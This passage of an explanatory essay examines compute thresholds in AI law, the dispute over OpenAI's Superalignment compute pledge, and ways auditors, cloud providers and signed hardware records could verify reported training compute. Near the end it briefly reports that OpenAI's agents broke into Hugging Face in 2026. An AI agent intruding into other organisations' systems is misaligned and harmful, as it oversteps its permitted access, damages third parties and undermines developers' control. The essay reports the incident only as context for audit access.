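The 2024 paper also goes further on policy than the 2020 report. Its options include requiring AI developers and cloud providers to report training compute, an international registry of AI chips, and privacy-preserving monitoring of what the chips are doing. Its authors disagree about which options are desirable. The 2020 report declined to advocate mandatory reporting of the kind in the first option, although the 2024 version would apply only to industrial-scale computing.

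The Transparency Index is less closely linked to the 2020 report. Wan and colleagues cite the report among the background sources for their original indicators on company policies, but they cite other work, including *Green AI*, for the indicators on compute. Jesse Dodge, who co-wrote *Green AI*, also worked on the Allen Institute's environmental account. Research on measuring AI's energy use therefore explains some of the best compute accounting at least as well as the 2020 report does.

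The legal thresholds and the recommendation are similar only in that both rely on compute figures. The thresholds set no standard for comparing research projects, and a government could have adopted them even if no one had proposed the pilot, since OpenAI had already singled out compute as measurable in 2018.

### Is compute a good guide to risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher and another author of the 2020 report, has become a prominent critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let newer, smaller models outperform older, larger ones. Hooker cites Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, which Meta's Llama 3 8B surpassed the following year. By the parameter formula, Falcon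 used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how people will use a model. Developers can improve answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, which adds to inference compute but leaves the training total unchanged. Specialised models can be dangerous with relatively little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The executive order tried to deal with one such case by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

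Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and defend it as a first filter. A regulator can estimate it cheaply before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Capability tests of each model above the threshold should then determine which precautions its developer must take. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to do some paperwork and testing, but the law need not treat the model as dangerous.

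The reply handles false alarms much better than missed dangers, because closer examination can clear a harmless model above the threshold but may never reach a dangerous one below it. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate smaller models. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent, so a developer that achieved dangerous capabilities with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the law unless it had also trained a larger model.

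Legislators can lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but doing so covers more developers, including small ones with little capacity for compliance. Raising the threshold as compute becomes cheaper spares those developers but exempts more capable models. California reduces this conflict by adding a revenue test that reserves the heaviest duties for large companies. Revenue is unrelated to compute, and company accountants already know how to calculate it.

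## Can an outsider check a reported compute figure?

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise about compute that outsiders could not check. It was setting up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Kahn attributed both claims to about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

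Even the team did not know exactly what the promise meant. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

A reporting standard would have had to define both the period and the total. "Secured" might mean only chips that OpenAI already had, or also capacity under contract for later delivery. The words "to date" tie the promise to the amount in July 2023, so the promised compute becomes a smaller share of capacity as the company grows. If capacity quadruples every year, 20% of the original amount is 5% of capacity after one year and just over 1% after two.

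The third term that needed a definition was what counted as use. OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. In a 2024 letter published on Senator Schatz's website, US senators asked the company whether it was dedicating 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. That August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". Safety is a broader category than superintelligence alignment, so this description made the target easier to meet.

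The 20% figure was hard for outsiders to check mainly because OpenAI had not published a definition of it and nobody outside the company had a right to see the compute budget. Measurement was a smaller problem, since OpenAI reviewed that budget every quarter and so presumably knew what the team was getting.

### An auditor's arithmetic

The 2020 report suggested that an auditor might uncover unreported work by comparing a lab's computing capacity with the compute it reported. For example, a lab that runs 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation performs about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the hardware formula. If the lab reports a single training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for that period, about two-thirds of the compute is unexplained.

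The gap proves very little, because a lab's chips also run experiments and serve customers. Final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so a third of a lab's compute would be an unusually large share for one run.

The capacity figure is also uncertain. At 20% utilisation the chips would perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60% they would perform 2.3 × 10^26. The unexplained share could therefore be from about a third to almost four-fifths. Differences in counting rules can widen the gap further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 including recomputation. That declaration would be honest under the Frontier Model Forum's rules.

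To learn more, the auditor would need records of everything else the chips did, including logs that assign chip time to each project, lists of experiments and unreleased models, the volume of customer requests, and idle periods. The auditor could then subtract all these uses from the total, which researchers call compute accounting. They would also have to check the declared uses, for example by rerunning part of the work to see whether it gives the same result.

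Suppose the records attribute 5 × 10^25 FLOP to experiments and 4 × 10^25 to customers. Roughly 10^25 FLOP remains, which is the most that any undeclared training run on these chips could have used. That is a tenth of California's threshold, but about equal to the EU's. If utilisation was really 44% instead of 40%, however, the chips performed another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to train a model above the EU threshold. For a lab of this size, rough accounting could rule out a hidden run at California's threshold, but ruling out one at the EU's would take much more precise measurement.

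### Checks on the developer's own figures

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. A large difference can expose a mistake, as with the billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the reporting rules. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to each formula and compare them with the developer's other disclosures.

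However, both estimates depend on information from the developer. Erben and colleagues conclude that comparing them cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because nobody has independently observed the hardware. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a regulator could rarely treat a small discrepancy as a sign of dishonesty. The comparison shows whether a developer's account is consistent, but outsiders must trust the developer for everything else.

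Energy records can provide a third estimate. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so over the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the chips alone would have used at most about 22 gigawatt-hours. Cooling and other equipment would add to the total. If the electricity meter showed several times as much, Meta would need to explain the difference, although the extra power might have gone to other work in the same building.

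Electricity use is a better guide to how long chips were busy than to how many operations they performed. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that a chip's power consumption rises considerably when it starts work but does not increase in proportion to its output. Engineers would have to calibrate the relationship between power and output for each type of chip.

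An energy reading from an electricity supplier would let outsiders rely on someone other than the developer. But the AI Act allows developers to document "known or estimated" energy consumption, and a developer can estimate it by multiplying chip-hours by the power each chip draws. A regulator couldn't use that estimate to check the chip-hours, because the developer calculated it from them.

### What cloud providers know

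Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which need accurate records to bill customers correctly. Heim and colleagues examined cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed people at six providers. Providers already record which hardware a customer has rented and for how long, and customers can do little or nothing to alter those records. Providers also monitor power consumption and traffic between machines, and some track how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

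The billing records set an upper limit on the compute used. In the example above, they would show 108 million chip-hours, or 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at its peak speed. Measurements of actual activity could lower this limit towards 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would still be an upper limit for any one training run, because the provider could not be sure that every operation belonged to that run.

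Software might help separate training from other work. Researchers have trained programs to identify AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

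An outsider who uses cloud records relies on the provider instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the two are independent, but Google and Meta operate their own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with their suppliers. If a lab uses several providers, each has only part of the record, so someone would have to combine the parts.

European regulators also have a legal problem, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their reported figures. A developer whose figures are accurate might welcome this, but the regulator would learn less about one that chose not to ask.

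### Signed records from the hardware

Chips could also produce evidence that does not depend on either company's bookkeeping. Some of the necessary technology is already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that NVIDIA's H100 has secret keys fused into it during manufacture, accepts only signed firmware at startup, and supports remote attestation.

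*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each piece of work. In the version that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would count the FLOP and prevent double counting. A developer could combine the receipts to show that it had not trained a model above a given compute threshold.

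Receipts cover only the chips that issue them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which each certificate represents a certain number of chip-hours. The certificates can account for all of a developer's compute only if the verifier can establish the total separately, for example by knowing how many chips the developer has and that nearly all of them were running nearly all the time.

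With such a system, outsiders would have to trust the chip manufacturer, the design of the recording system and whoever counted the chips, rather than the developer's logs. They would still need accounting rules, for instance on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Where auditing stands

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, who was also the first author of the 2020 report, wrote it with a new group of co-authors. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and compute records become more important at each successive level. In the table, cryptographic provenance means mathematical evidence attached to a record that shows where it came from and that nobody has changed it. The dates and costs are rough estimates from January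 2026.

| Level | Main evidence about compute | Undisclosed training runs | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Company's statements about its training process | Cannot detect | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Cannot detect | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance | Can detect major runs | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |
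| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Can detect even relatively small runs | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible, although elsewhere in the paper they call the third only "very difficult". They expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

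An audit at the second level might still have settled much of the dispute about Superalignment. Once OpenAI had defined the 20%, an auditor could have looked up the team's share in the allocation records, assuming the records were genuine. Ruling out a secret training run is much harder because the auditor must show that nothing is missing from the records, so compute accounting with cryptographic provenance first appears at the third level.

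Opinions differ on how soon such accounting could be ready. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated its feasibility as medium and gave a timescale of less than a year. Seven months later, Brundage and colleagues thought early 2027 was optimistic. Their standard is more demanding, since the third level also requires auditors to monitor the company continuously and examine anything that concerns them.

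One pilot has tested part of the technology. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to run model evaluations inside the H100's secure enclaves, which are meant to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. The partners used only small models that were not in commercial service, and they tested the models' capabilities rather than measuring training compute. Brundage and colleagues say such techniques must become significantly more efficient to be practical for frontier models.

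The 2020 report cited one measurement of how much an enclave slows training. A small image classifier took 12.9 minutes per pass through its data inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, compared with 12.3 minutes outside, a slowdown of about 5%. This is weak evidence about training on tens of thousands of specialised chips, where the machines must constantly exchange data.

Some improvements don't require new hardware. Auditors could work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, as bank supervisors do at the largest financial institutions. Whistleblower rewards could encourage staff to report unrecorded compute. In the Superalignment case, for example, everything the public learned about the team's actual share of compute came from people who knew its work, and several of them feared that speaking openly would cost them their equity in the company.

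### Who should see the figures?

The 2020 report left open who should have access to compute accounts. Brundage and colleagues now favour giving auditors confidential access, publishing a summary of their findings, and sending the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They argue that much of the relevant information is legitimately secret and takes expertise to interpret, so publishing more of it would not be enough to establish trust.

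The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed records. Competitors could use a log of every experiment to learn which ideas a lab had tried, which had failed and what it planned next. A map of the lab's computing clusters might help someone attack them. In arms control, this problem is called the transparency-security trade-off, because the facts that would reassure one side are often facts the other needs to protect.

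A compute total reveals much less than the logs, though it can still help a rival. The parameter formula links compute, model size and the amount of training data, so anyone who knows two of them can work out the third. But OpenAI published a total for GPT-3, Meta published one for Llama 3.1 405B, and outside researchers estimate totals for many other models. Withholding the total therefore protects a developer less than withholding the logs, and it deprives researchers of the comparison that the 2020 report was meant to make possible.

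A lab could publish its compute total and its counting rules, and let an auditor check them against the logs. Researchers could then compare projects without seeing commercial secrets. However, the company would normally choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, which has caused recurring problems in other industries. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the companies they examine.

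Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for a trusted auditor. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. A developer could prove, for instance, that a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and anyone could check the proof. Such a proof would suit regulators better than researchers, who need to know the actual amount. The technique also requires too much computation to be practical at scale today.

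For now, an outsider's access depends largely on what the company agrees to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. An auditor working on similar terms might be able to confirm the compute used in one training run, but accounting for all the work of 50,000 chips would require the authority to request records beyond those agreed in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of such a request against the company, as financial auditors already do.
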